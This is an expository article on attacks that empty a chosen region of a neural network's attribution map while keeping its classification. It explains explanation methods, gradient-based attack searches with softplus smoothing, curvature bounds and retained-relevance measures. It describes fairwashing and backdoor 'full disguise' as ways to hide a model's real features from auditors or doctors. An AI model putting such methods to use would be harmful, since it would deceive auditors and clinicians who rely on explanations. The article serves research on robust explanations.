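# Attacks that erase part of a neural network's explanation, and how to measure what survives

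## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean to erase part of one?

An attribution map is an array, the same size as a neural network's input, that gives each pixel a score for its part in the network's classification. Overlaid in colour on a photograph, it highlights the evidence for the classification, such as a dog's muzzle rather than the grass behind it. Researchers also call it a heatmap or a saliency map. The score of a pixel, or the total for a group of pixels, is called its relevance, and the procedure that computes the map from a network and an image is called an explanation method. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list regulatory audits, debugging models and scientific discovery among the uses of such methods.

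These uses assume that if two images look alike and the network classifies them the same way, their maps will also be similar. Since 2017 researchers have shown that this is not always true. An attacker can change the map by altering the image imperceptibly or by altering the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In region erasure, the classification stays the same, but a chosen region of the map, such as the centre, is left with almost no relevance.

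### Class scores and gradients

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed set of classes. Given an image $x$, which for the network is a long list of pixel values, it computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x).$$

Many layers of simple units turn the pixels into scores. A very common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so its response has a sharp bend at zero. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax, but explanation methods mostly work on the raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

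The gradient of a class score has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score changes when that value moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues explained its use with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$, where the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient at that image gives the function's weights. Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels.

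### Eight explanation methods

Gradient saliency, the oldest method in this field, uses the gradient directly. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels, which gives $|\partial S_c / \partial x_i|$ for pixel $i$. This score has a weakness, because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no relevance, although the whole output depends on it.

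Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. For a linear model, this is the pixel's exact contribution to the score. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background always gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it.

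Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat stretches by starting from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual image:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input receives a score of 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the baseline, a property called completeness. However, the individual scores can depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a recent survey of these methods,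 gives the example of the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1, so an input can score zero even without an attack.

DeepLIFT also compares the image with a reference, but it follows the difference through the network layer by layer. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, required the inputs' contributions to sum to the change in the output, $\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$. In the basic version, each nonlinear unit gets a multiplier equal to the change in its output divided by the change in its input, which is a slope over a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. They illustrated the benefit with a ReLU that switches on at $x = 10$. Under gradient times input, the contribution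 of $x$ jumps from 0 to about 10 at that point, while under DeepLIFT it grows smoothly from 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begins with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, down to the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $k$ through weight $w_{ik}$, its part of the relevance $R_k$ is

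$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so two papers reporting results for "LRP" may have computed different things. For example, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule that counts only positive weights in most layers. In networks with ReLU units and no bias terms, the plain LRP rule gives the same result as gradient times input.

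*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which adds one rule to the ordinary backward pass. Each ReLU passes the signal back only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and the signal itself is positive. The resulting pictures are clean, but Shrikumar and colleagues noted that the rule can hide inputs that count against the class.

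*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes its map at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual feature at each position. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes the map as $\text{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$. For VGG, a family of networks that many of the attack experiments use, the map has only 14 by 14 cells. When the map is enlarged to fit an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

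SmoothGrad is an add-on to other methods. Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by noise too faint for a person to see and plotted the gradient at one pixel along the way. It swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that a local average would mean more than the value at any single point, and proposed

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k),$$

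where $M_c$ is the gradient map and each $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of random noise. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and beyond 50 samples they saw little further change.

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad therefore average over many inputs. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations, by its inventors' estimate, and SmoothGrad needs one per noisy copy. The other six methods are pointwise, meaning they need one backward pass at the image itself. DeepLIFT also uses a reference image, but it doesn't average over the inputs in between. This affects an attacker's task, because a pointwise map depends on the network's behaviour at one image rather than many.

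### Scaling the map

The raw scores of these methods come in different units, and some carry signs. To compare maps, researchers scale each one so that it sums to one. With raw scores $r_i$, the scaled map is

$$m_i = \frac{|r_i|}{\sum_j |r_j|}.$$

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), the first paper to attack explanations in this way, scaled its maps so that an attack would have to change the relative importance of pixels. Without scaling, an attacker could claim success by dimming the entire map evenly, which would leave every pixel's rank unchanged. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, since both count as relevance.

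The region share of a region $A$ is the fraction of the scaled map's relevance that lies inside it, $\sum_{i \in A} m_i$. If a map spread its relevance evenly, a region covering a quarter of the image would have a share of 0.25. Because the map is scaled, any relevance an attacker removes from $A$ reappears elsewhere on the map, so a viewer sees other parts of the picture light up more strongly than before.

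### The three conditions of region erasure

An attack erases region $A$ if three things are true afterwards:

1. The network still assigns the image to the same class.
2. The change is small. For an attack on the image, this means that the new image $x'$ looks the same as $x$; a common requirement is that no pixel value moves by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. For an attack on the network, it means that accuracy on ordinary images hardly falls.
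3. The region share of $A$ is close to zero.

The first condition is stricter in some papers than in others. Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the predicted label stay the same, so the network's confidence could change. Dombrowski and colleagues required all the class probabilities to stay approximately constant, so that a user who also reads the probabilities would notice nothing.

Rieger and Hansen (2020) give the clearest example of the third condition in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. Their attack aimed to blank a square in the middle of the map, a quarter of the image in size. They chose the size and position ad hoc, assuming that the centre of a photograph usually holds something useful for the classification. They reported the shares before and after the attack without setting a cut-off for "close to zero". All three conditions concern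 only the map, so the network may still rely on pixels to which the map gives no relevance.

Region erasure differs from the better-known adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. Baniecki and Biecek write the difference in symbols, where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the explanation method, $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. An ordinary adversarial example has $f(x) \neq f(x')$, while an attack on the explanation has $f(x) \approx f(x')$ and $g(f, x) \neq g(f, x')$. Anyone who looks at the picture can notice a wrong label, but Ghorbani and colleagues warned that an attack may be especially hard to detect when the label is right.

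In a target-map attack, the attacker chooses a complete map in advance and changes the image until the image's map resembles the chosen one. Dombrowski and colleagues gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and produced another map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". This is more demanding than region erasure, because the target specifies a value for every pixel, while erasure specifies only one sum and leaves the rest of the map free. A target map with a blank in the right place would also erase the region, so where target-map attacks succeed, erasure probably can too.

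### What an attacker can change and know

An input attack changes the image but not the network. It works on one image at a time, adjusting the pixels step by step in whichever direction lowers the region's attribution. A model manipulation changes the network's weights so that the maps are misleading for many or all images. Baniecki and Biecek add two attacks on the training process. An attacker can poison the training data or plant a backdoor that takes effect only when an image contains a particular trigger pattern.

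Attackers also differ in what they know, independently of what they control. With full access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients to search efficiently for a suitable change. With query access, the attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs; Baniecki and Biecek note that methods exist for this case too. The attacker may or may not also know which explanation method the user will apply. Rieger and Hansen studied both possibilities, in each case assuming that the attacker knows every weight and controls the image but cannot change the network. They considered this more realistic than an attacker who rewrites the weights. It could happen with VGG16, the network they attacked, because anyone can download and study it, while a user would run an untouched copy.

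The realistic assumption depends on who the attacker is. Someone who submits a photograph to another party's system can alter only the photograph, while a company that trains its own network and then presents it to an auditor can alter anything.

### Why hide a region?

The standard example is a company facing an audit. It might engage in fairwashing, which means manipulating a model so that its explanations hide the features it really uses and show harmless ones instead. Rieger and Hansen take the term from 2019 work by Aïvodji and colleagues, and illustrate it with a firm that wants to conceal discrimination in its hiring. If the firm's network read photographs of applicants, the sensitive attribute would be a region of the image, such as a head covering, and the firm would want that region to be blank in the attribution map.

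This motive fits model manipulation better than it fits the input attacks in Rieger and Hansen's experiments. A firm that could alter only images would have to doctor every photograph the auditor tests, so an auditor could defeat it by bringing new photographs. Altering the model's weights would work on those photographs too.

The usual example of an input attack comes from medicine. Ghorbani and colleagues imagined a network that classifies a pathology image as malignant, and a doctor who uses the map to decide where to look or take a biopsy. An attacker who removed the relevance from the lesion would lead the doctor to look elsewhere, while the network's diagnosis stayed correct. Ghorbani and colleagues also mention lenders and borrowers who want to know why an algorithm has labelled someone a credit risk.

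An attacker may also want to hide another attack. Someone who has tricked a network into a wrong label might want to keep the map from highlighting the tampered part of the image. Baniecki and Biecek list a backdoor attack of this type under the name "full disguise". The trigger changes the classification, but the explanation looks normal.

All of these motives are hypothetical. Rieger and Hansen, Ghorbani and colleagues, and Dombrowski and colleagues describe what an attacker could do or might want to do, but none of them names an employer, lender or hospital where it happened. Baniecki and Biecek go further and write of "a real threat" in systems that help judges decide on bail, but they are judging what is at stake, not reporting an incident. In the documented cases, researchers attacked networks of their own choosing in the laboratory.

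## How can a small change to the image empty a region of the map?

An attacker who controls only the image searches step by step for a change that empties the region. The search can succeed because a tiny change to the image can turn the gradient of the class score in a new direction while hardly changing the score itself. This can happen near a bend in the function the network computes.

### A network with two pixels

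The smallest example needs two pixels and one ReLU:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

If $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, the ReLU adds the difference and the output is $x_1$. Otherwise the ReLU adds nothing and the output is $x_2$. The network therefore outputs the larger of the two pixels.

At the image (1.01, 1.00) the output is 1.01. Only pixel 1 affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0) and gradient saliency gives all the relevance to pixel 1. An attacker can darken pixel 1 by 0.01 and brighten pixel 2 by 0.01, which gives the image (1.00, 1.01). The output is still 1.01, but the gradient is now (0, 1) and all the relevance lies on pixel 2. If the chosen region is pixel 1, its region share drops from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same reversal, because the pixel that is larger in the image is also larger all along the line from black.

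Larger ReLU networks have the same structure. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function with a constant gradient. When a ReLU switches, the network becomes a different linear function, so the gradient jumps while the score changes continuously. Sarpong and Commey call the prediction piecewise linear and the attribution piecewise constant.

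How much an attacker must change the image depends on its distance from a useful border. Starting from (1.5, 1.0), the attacker would have to raise pixel 2 by 0.5 to empty pixel 1 without changing the output. The attacker could also move both pixels to just past (1.25, 1.25), but the output would then fall to about 1.25. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that networks with many parameters have many such borders, and that the maps of images near one are especially fragile.

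### The search procedure

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attack as a constrained problem. Write $m(x)$ for the scaled map of image $x$, $\delta$ for the change to the image, and $D$ for a measure of how far the map has moved in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(m(x),\, m(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x),$$

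where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. No formula gives the best $\delta$ for a deep network, so they approximate it in small steps:

1. Start with the original image, $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in that gradient: $x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla D)$.
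4. If any pixel value is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. After $P$ rounds, discard every intermediate image that the network assigns to a different class, and return the one with the highest $D$ among the rest.

They used 300 rounds, a step of 0.5 and values of $\epsilon$ up to 8. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change of 8 is about 3 per cent of the range. Step 3 uses only the sign, so pixels with a weak influence on $D$ move as far as pixels with a strong one. A pixel can reach the limit of 8 in 16 rounds, so the search has many rounds left to reverse earlier moves.

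The attacker doesn't use the classification to choose the direction of a step and only checks it at the end, so the method relies on most of the intermediate images keeping their label. In the paper's first three examples, all with $\epsilon = 8$, the network's confidence in its original class even rose.

Ghorbani and colleagues give three choices of $D$, where $x'$ is the altered image:

- The top-k attack lowers the pixels that mattered most at the start. It uses $D = -\sum_{i \in B} m_i(x')$, where $B$ is the set of the $k$ pixels with the highest relevance in the original map.
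- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by relevance. Here $D$ is the distance between the old centre and the new one.
- The targeted attack raises the relevance of a region $T$ that the attacker has picked, with $D = \sum_{i \in T} m_i(x')$.

They also tried random noise, adding or subtracting $\epsilon$ at each pixel. This scrambled the relevance of individual pixels and small patches but left the overall shape of the map mostly unchanged, so emptying a whole region takes a directed search.

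### From the top pixels to a fixed region

To turn the top-k attack into region erasure, the attacker replaces the set $B$ with a fixed region $A$:

$$D_A(x') = -\sum_{i \in A} m_i(x').$$

This is the region share with a minus sign, so its highest possible value is zero, when the region is completely empty. The formula is almost the same as for the top-k attack, but the task is different. The top-k attack can succeed by moving relevance from one pixel to its neighbour, so a dog's muzzle might remain the brightest part of the map, with different pixels lit up inside it. If $A$ covers the muzzle, the neighbouring pixels count too, and the attack has to move the relevance out of $A$.

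The attacker can lower the region share by reducing the raw scores inside $A$ or by raising the raw scores outside it. If the region ends up nearly empty, the scores inside have usually fallen, because raising the outside scores alone would take a very large increase. For example, if $A$ starts with a share of 0.25, the outside holds three times as much relevance as the inside. At a share of 0.01, it holds 99 times as much, so if the inside scores stayed the same, the attacker would have to multiply the outside relevance by 33.

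Rieger and Hansen credit the goal of a "blank space" in the map to Ghorbani and colleagues, both in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) and in their 2020 workshop paper. But Ghorbani and colleagues list only the top-k, mass-centre and targeted attacks. On a scaled map, lowering the relevance in $A$ is the same as a targeted attack that raises the relevance outside $A$, but the blank square as a stated goal seems to be Rieger and Hansen's own. They describe it only in words, without a formula.

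### Erasure as a target map

Dombrowski and colleagues set up the search differently. Their target-map attack changes the image to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h(x')$ is the map of the altered image, $h^t$ is the target map and $g(x)$ is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term measures the distance from the target map. The second measures how much the outputs have changed, and the number $\gamma$ sets its weight relative to the first.

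Region erasure is the case in which the target is zero throughout $A$. If $s$ is the region share of $A$ in the original map, a natural target is

$$h^t_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in A,\\[2pt] h_i(x)/(1-s) & \text{if } i \notin A. \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $1-s$ makes the target sum to one again. The first term of the loss then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in A} h_i(x')^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \notin A} \big(h_i(x') - h^t_i\big)^2.$$

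The sum over $A$ is the term that erases the region. The sum over the other pixels keeps the rest of the map looking like the original, which might help an attacker avoid suspicion. An attacker who doesn't care about that can drop the second sum.

Unlike $D_A$, which is a plain sum, this loss squares each pixel's relevance, so it depends on how the relevance is spread. Suppose that $A$ still holds a tenth of the map's relevance. The squared sum is 0.01 if all of it sits on one pixel, but only 0.00001 if it is spread evenly over 1,000 pixels. $D_A$ is the same in both cases. Minimising the squares therefore removes bright spots first and may leave faint relevance spread across the region.

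To keep the classification the same, Ghorbani and colleagues discard images whose label has changed, while Dombrowski and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for changes in the network's outputs, which applies at every step. Their loss, as written, has no term for the size of the change to the image. The search starts at the original image, takes small steps and keeps pixel values within the valid range, and they compared the images afterwards. On VGG-16, with 100 images for each explanation method, no image changed class, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001.

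The weights must be chosen carefully because the entries in a scaled map are tiny. With 224 by 224 pixels, the average entry is about 0.00002, and its square is about 0.0000000004. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiplied the squared error between the maps by $10^{11}$. For most methods they ran 1,500 steps of ordinary gradient descent, in which a pixel with a stronger influence moves further. For integrated gradients they ran 500 steps, each of which averaged the gradient over 30 points between the baseline and the image. Rieger and Hansen built their own attacks on this code and kept its settings unless they noted otherwise.

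### Why the search stalls on a ReLU network

Both searches depend on how the map changes when a pixel changes. Gradient saliency is already a first derivative of the score, so the slope of the map is a second derivative. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at an input of zero, where it is undefined.

In the two-pixel network, the map at (1.01, 1.00) is (1, 0) and stays (1, 0) under any sufficiently small change, so the slope of the region share is zero. Step 3 of the search then has no sign to follow and leaves the image unchanged, even though a step of 0.01 in the right direction would empty pixel 1. Gradient times input does have some slope, because each score includes the pixel's own value as a factor. But within a linear piece, following this slope only moves pixels towards black, and the slope doesn't show where the next border lies.

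Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues solve the problem in the same way. During the search, they replace every ReLU with a softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve bends, from gently when $\beta$ is small to almost like a ReLU when it is large. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that the second derivative of softplus peaks at $\beta/4$, at the centre of the bend. In the ReLU limit, the second derivative becomes a Dirac spike, which is infinitely narrow and infinitely tall with a total area of one. Softplus spreads the same area over a width of roughly $1/\beta$, so a search can detect the bend before reaching it.

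With softplus in place of the ReLU, the share of pixel 1 in the two-pixel network is

$$m_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x_1 - x_2)}}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, the share at (1.01, 1.00) is 0.525. It rises at a rate of 2.5 as $x_1$ increases and falls at the same rate as $x_2$ increases. The search therefore lowers the share by darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2, and a single signed step of 0.01 leads to (1.00, 1.01). In the softened network, this step lowers the share only slightly, from 0.525 to 0.475, but when the attacker puts the ReLU back, the same step lowers the share from 1 to 0.

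For this reason, the attack always ends with a test on the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues, like Rieger and Hansen, use softplus only to create the image, then compute the final map with ReLUs. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that images made with the softened network worked against the original. The attacker never changes the user's network and uses the softened copy only on their own computer.

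The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise. At (1.01, 1.00) the slope of the share is 2.5 for $\beta = 10$, about 20 for $\beta = 100$, and only 0.05 for $\beta = 1{,}000$, because the bend has become too narrow to reach the image. If $\beta$ is too small, on the other hand, the softened network has different maps from the real one, and success on the copy may not carry over. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore let $\beta$ grow during the search:

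$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T},$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\beta$ rises from $\beta_0 = 10$ to $\beta_e = 100$. This gave slightly better results than a fixed value, but they did not consider it essential. For DenseNet-121, a deeper network, they used 30 to 300, since at lower values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map. For LRP they saw no speed-up from increasing $\beta$. Its rules pass relevance down through activations and weights, so its slope does not explicitly depend on the second derivative of the ReLU.

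The same method works on more recent models. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. One term in their loss moves the map towards an unrelated concept, and another preserves the prediction. They minimised this loss with signed gradient steps, clipped pixel values to the valid range and limited how many pixels could change. The map in this experiment compares each patch of the image with a piece of text. Computing it takes only a forward pass, so its gradient needs no second derivative. Across three datasets and three versions of the model, the reported change in the predicted probabilities never exceeded 0.004. They aimed to redirect the map rather than empty a region, but redirecting relevance also removes it from where it was.

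### Why the classification survives

An attack that changed the map would be of little use if it usually changed the label too. Let $g(x)$ now stand for the score of the predicted class alone. For a smooth network and a small change $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

$$\nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x) \approx H\,\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the score. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes.

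If the attacker picks a $\delta$ perpendicular to the gradient, the term $\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta$ is zero. The score then changes only through the squared term, while the map changes in direct proportion to $\delta$. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller therefore shrinks the change in the map by a factor of ten and the change in the score by a factor of a hundred. The softened two-pixel network is an example at the point where its pixels are equal. The gradient there is (0.5, 0.5), and the map changes fastest when one pixel is raised and the other lowered by the same amount, a direction exactly perpendicular to the gradient.

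Ghorbani and colleagues used the Hessian to work out which networks are vulnerable. The attack can work only on a nonlinear model. A linear model, $g(x) = w \cdot x$, has a Hessian of zero and the same gradient $w$ for every image, so no change to the image can alter its gradient map.

They then considered a single unit, $g(x) = \phi(w \cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is a smooth curve. The relative change in the gradient at every pixel is

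$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\,\phi''(w \cdot x)}{\phi'(w \cdot x)}.$$

If every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and the weight vector has a fixed length, this sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. This is why Ghorbani and colleagues expect larger images to be more fragile.

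A single unit is a limited model of region erasure for two reasons. First, Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the direction that changes its gradient most also changes its score most, so an attacker can't alter one without the other. Second, the gradient changes by the same factor at every pixel. Scaling the map to sum to one cancels this factor and leaves the map unchanged, so the attacker can't move relevance from one region to another.

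That takes at least two units with different weights. In a network with one hidden layer,

$$g(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \phi(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \nabla g(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \phi'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j,$$

the gradient is a mixture of the units' weight vectors $w_j$, and the image determines how much each one contributes. An attacker can empty a region by pushing the units that draw on it onto a flat part of their curve, while other units make up for the lost score.

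For this network, Ghorbani and colleagues assumed that the weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. The change that affects the map most then points along the weight vector of a single unit, while the gradient combines the vectors of all the units. These two directions are generally not parallel, and the angle between them depends on how many units contribute. With $n$ equal contributions, its cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 units give an angle of about 84 degrees.

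They also measured this angle in a trained network, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The direction that changes the map most was usually nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the score most. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space of that size are almost always nearly perpendicular. But the attacker only needs the two directions to differ, unlike in the single unit, where they coincide.

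An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs. To a first approximation, keeping all of them constant places 1,000 linear conditions on the 150,528 values that the attacker can change. That leaves at least 149,528 independent directions in which the attacker can move the image. The searches don't follow these directions exactly, because signed steps and clipping move the image away from them, so the attacker still needs a penalty or a final check on the label.

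### How far can the map turn?

Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric limit on how much the map can change. All images with the same score for the predicted class form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. If the attacker keeps the score constant, the image moves along the surface, and the map can change only as fast as the surface bends.

In the two-pixel network, the surface is a line with a right-angled corner. All images with an output of 1.01 have either $x_1 = 1.01$ and a smaller $x_2$, or $x_2 = 1.01$ and a smaller $x_1$. The attack moves the image from one arm of the corner to the other, which turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

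Their Theorem 1 applies to networks with softplus units:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $p$ and $p_0$ are the original and the altered image. Both have the same score, and both lie in a small neighbourhood of $p$ in which the surface is a single connected piece.
- $h(p)$ is the gradient divided by its length. It has length one instead of a sum of one, but the relative size of the pixels' scores is the same, and so is the condition for an empty region.
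- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on this piece of the surface. Principal curvatures give the rate at which the perpendicular direction turns per unit of distance.
- $d_g(p, p_0)$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ that stays on the surface.
- $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus.
- $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the network's weights and on a minimum length for the gradient. The theorem assumes that the gradient is never shorter than this minimum.

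Dombrowski and colleagues first prove that the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a number computed from the weights. They then show that the bending of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. Together, these limit every principal curvature to $\beta C$. Finally, they add up the turning along the shortest path. The total turning can't exceed the maximum rate of turning times the length of the path.

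The two-pixel network is simple enough to compare the bound with the real change. Moving from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) gives the following values:

| Unit | Largest curvature | Upper bound on the change in $h$ | Actual change in $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 71 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 707 | 13 | 1.41 |
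| ReLU | infinite at the corner | none | 1.41 |

The bound is almost exact for a gentle bend but useless for a sharp one, because it then exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two vectors of length one. The table also shows why a smoother network has steadier maps, which is the basis of one family of defences.

Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish geodesic distance from ordinary distance. Two images can be close together in a straight line but much further apart along a curved surface. In the ReLU version of the example, the straight line between the two images is 0.014 long, while the path around the corner is 0.02 long. In a deep network the difference can be much larger, so two images that look identical may have very different maps even if the curvature is moderate.

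The theorem concerns the whole map, but a version for a single region follows from it. If the attack leaves region $A$ completely empty, the map must have changed by at least as much as $A$ contained. Writing $h_A(p)$ for the part of the original map inside $A$, this gives

$$d_g(p, p_0) \;\ge\; \frac{\|h_A(p)\|}{|\lambda_{\max}|}.$$

In the two-pixel network with $\beta = 10$, a path must be at least 0.10 long to empty pixel 1, which is about seven times as long as the path in the example. With a ReLU, the curvature has no upper limit, so the minimum distance falls to zero.

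Theorem 1 requires the score to stay exactly the same, which real attacks do not achieve. In their 2020 follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues removed this condition. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$ (measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x')\| \;\le\; H^*\, L,$$

where $L$ is the length of any path from $x$ to $x'$, including the straight line. For the two-pixel network with $\beta = 100$, this limits the change in the gradient to 0.71, and the actual change is 0.65. They also extended their limit on the Hessian to ReLU networks by treating the second derivative as a Dirac spike, so that the result depends only on the weights.

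These results are upper limits. High curvature allows a large change in the map but does not guarantee that a small change to the image will empty a particular region. The evidence that small changes can do this comes from running the attacks. The proofs cover only the gradient map. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated LRP and guided backpropagation, and thought similar results should hold for methods that propagate relevance, but they left the proof to future work.

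## How do you measure how much of the explanation survives?

An attribution map of a typical photograph has about 50,000 scores, and an attack can change all of them, so researchers summarise the damage with a few measures. Some cover only the chosen region, while others compare the whole map before and after the attack. These measures can give completely different results, even for a map of 16 pixels.

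Write $m$ for the scaled map before the attack, $m'$ for the scaled map after it, and $d$ for the number of pixels. In this example, the chosen region $A$ is the four centre pixels. They hold 0.10 each before the attack, and the twelve outer pixels hold 0.05 each. Two attacks empty the centre. The even attack spreads the displaced relevance over all the outer pixels, while the corner attack piles most of it on one corner:

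$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.10&0.10&0.05\\0.05&0.10&0.10&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{before}}\quad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.08&0.08&0.08\\0.08&0.01&0.01&0.08\\0.08&0.01&0.01&0.08\\0.08&0.08&0.08&0.08\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{even attack}}\quad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.63&0.03&0.03&0.03\\0.03&0.01&0.01&0.03\\0.03&0.01&0.01&0.03\\0.03&0.03&0.03&0.03\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{corner attack}}$$

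### Relevance inside the region

Let $s$ be the region share of $A$ before the attack and $s'$ its share afterwards. Retained relevance is the ratio of the two:

$$R = \frac{s'}{s}.$$

In the example, both attacks lower the share from 0.40 to 0.04, so the retained relevance is 10 per cent. Rieger and Hansen reported this percentage for their blank squares. It directly measures what matters most about region erasure, but it doesn't show where the relevance went, so the two attacks score the same. It is also unstable when the region held little relevance before the attack. A rise in the share from 0.001 to 0.003 gives a retained relevance of 300 per cent, although the region holds almost no relevance either time.

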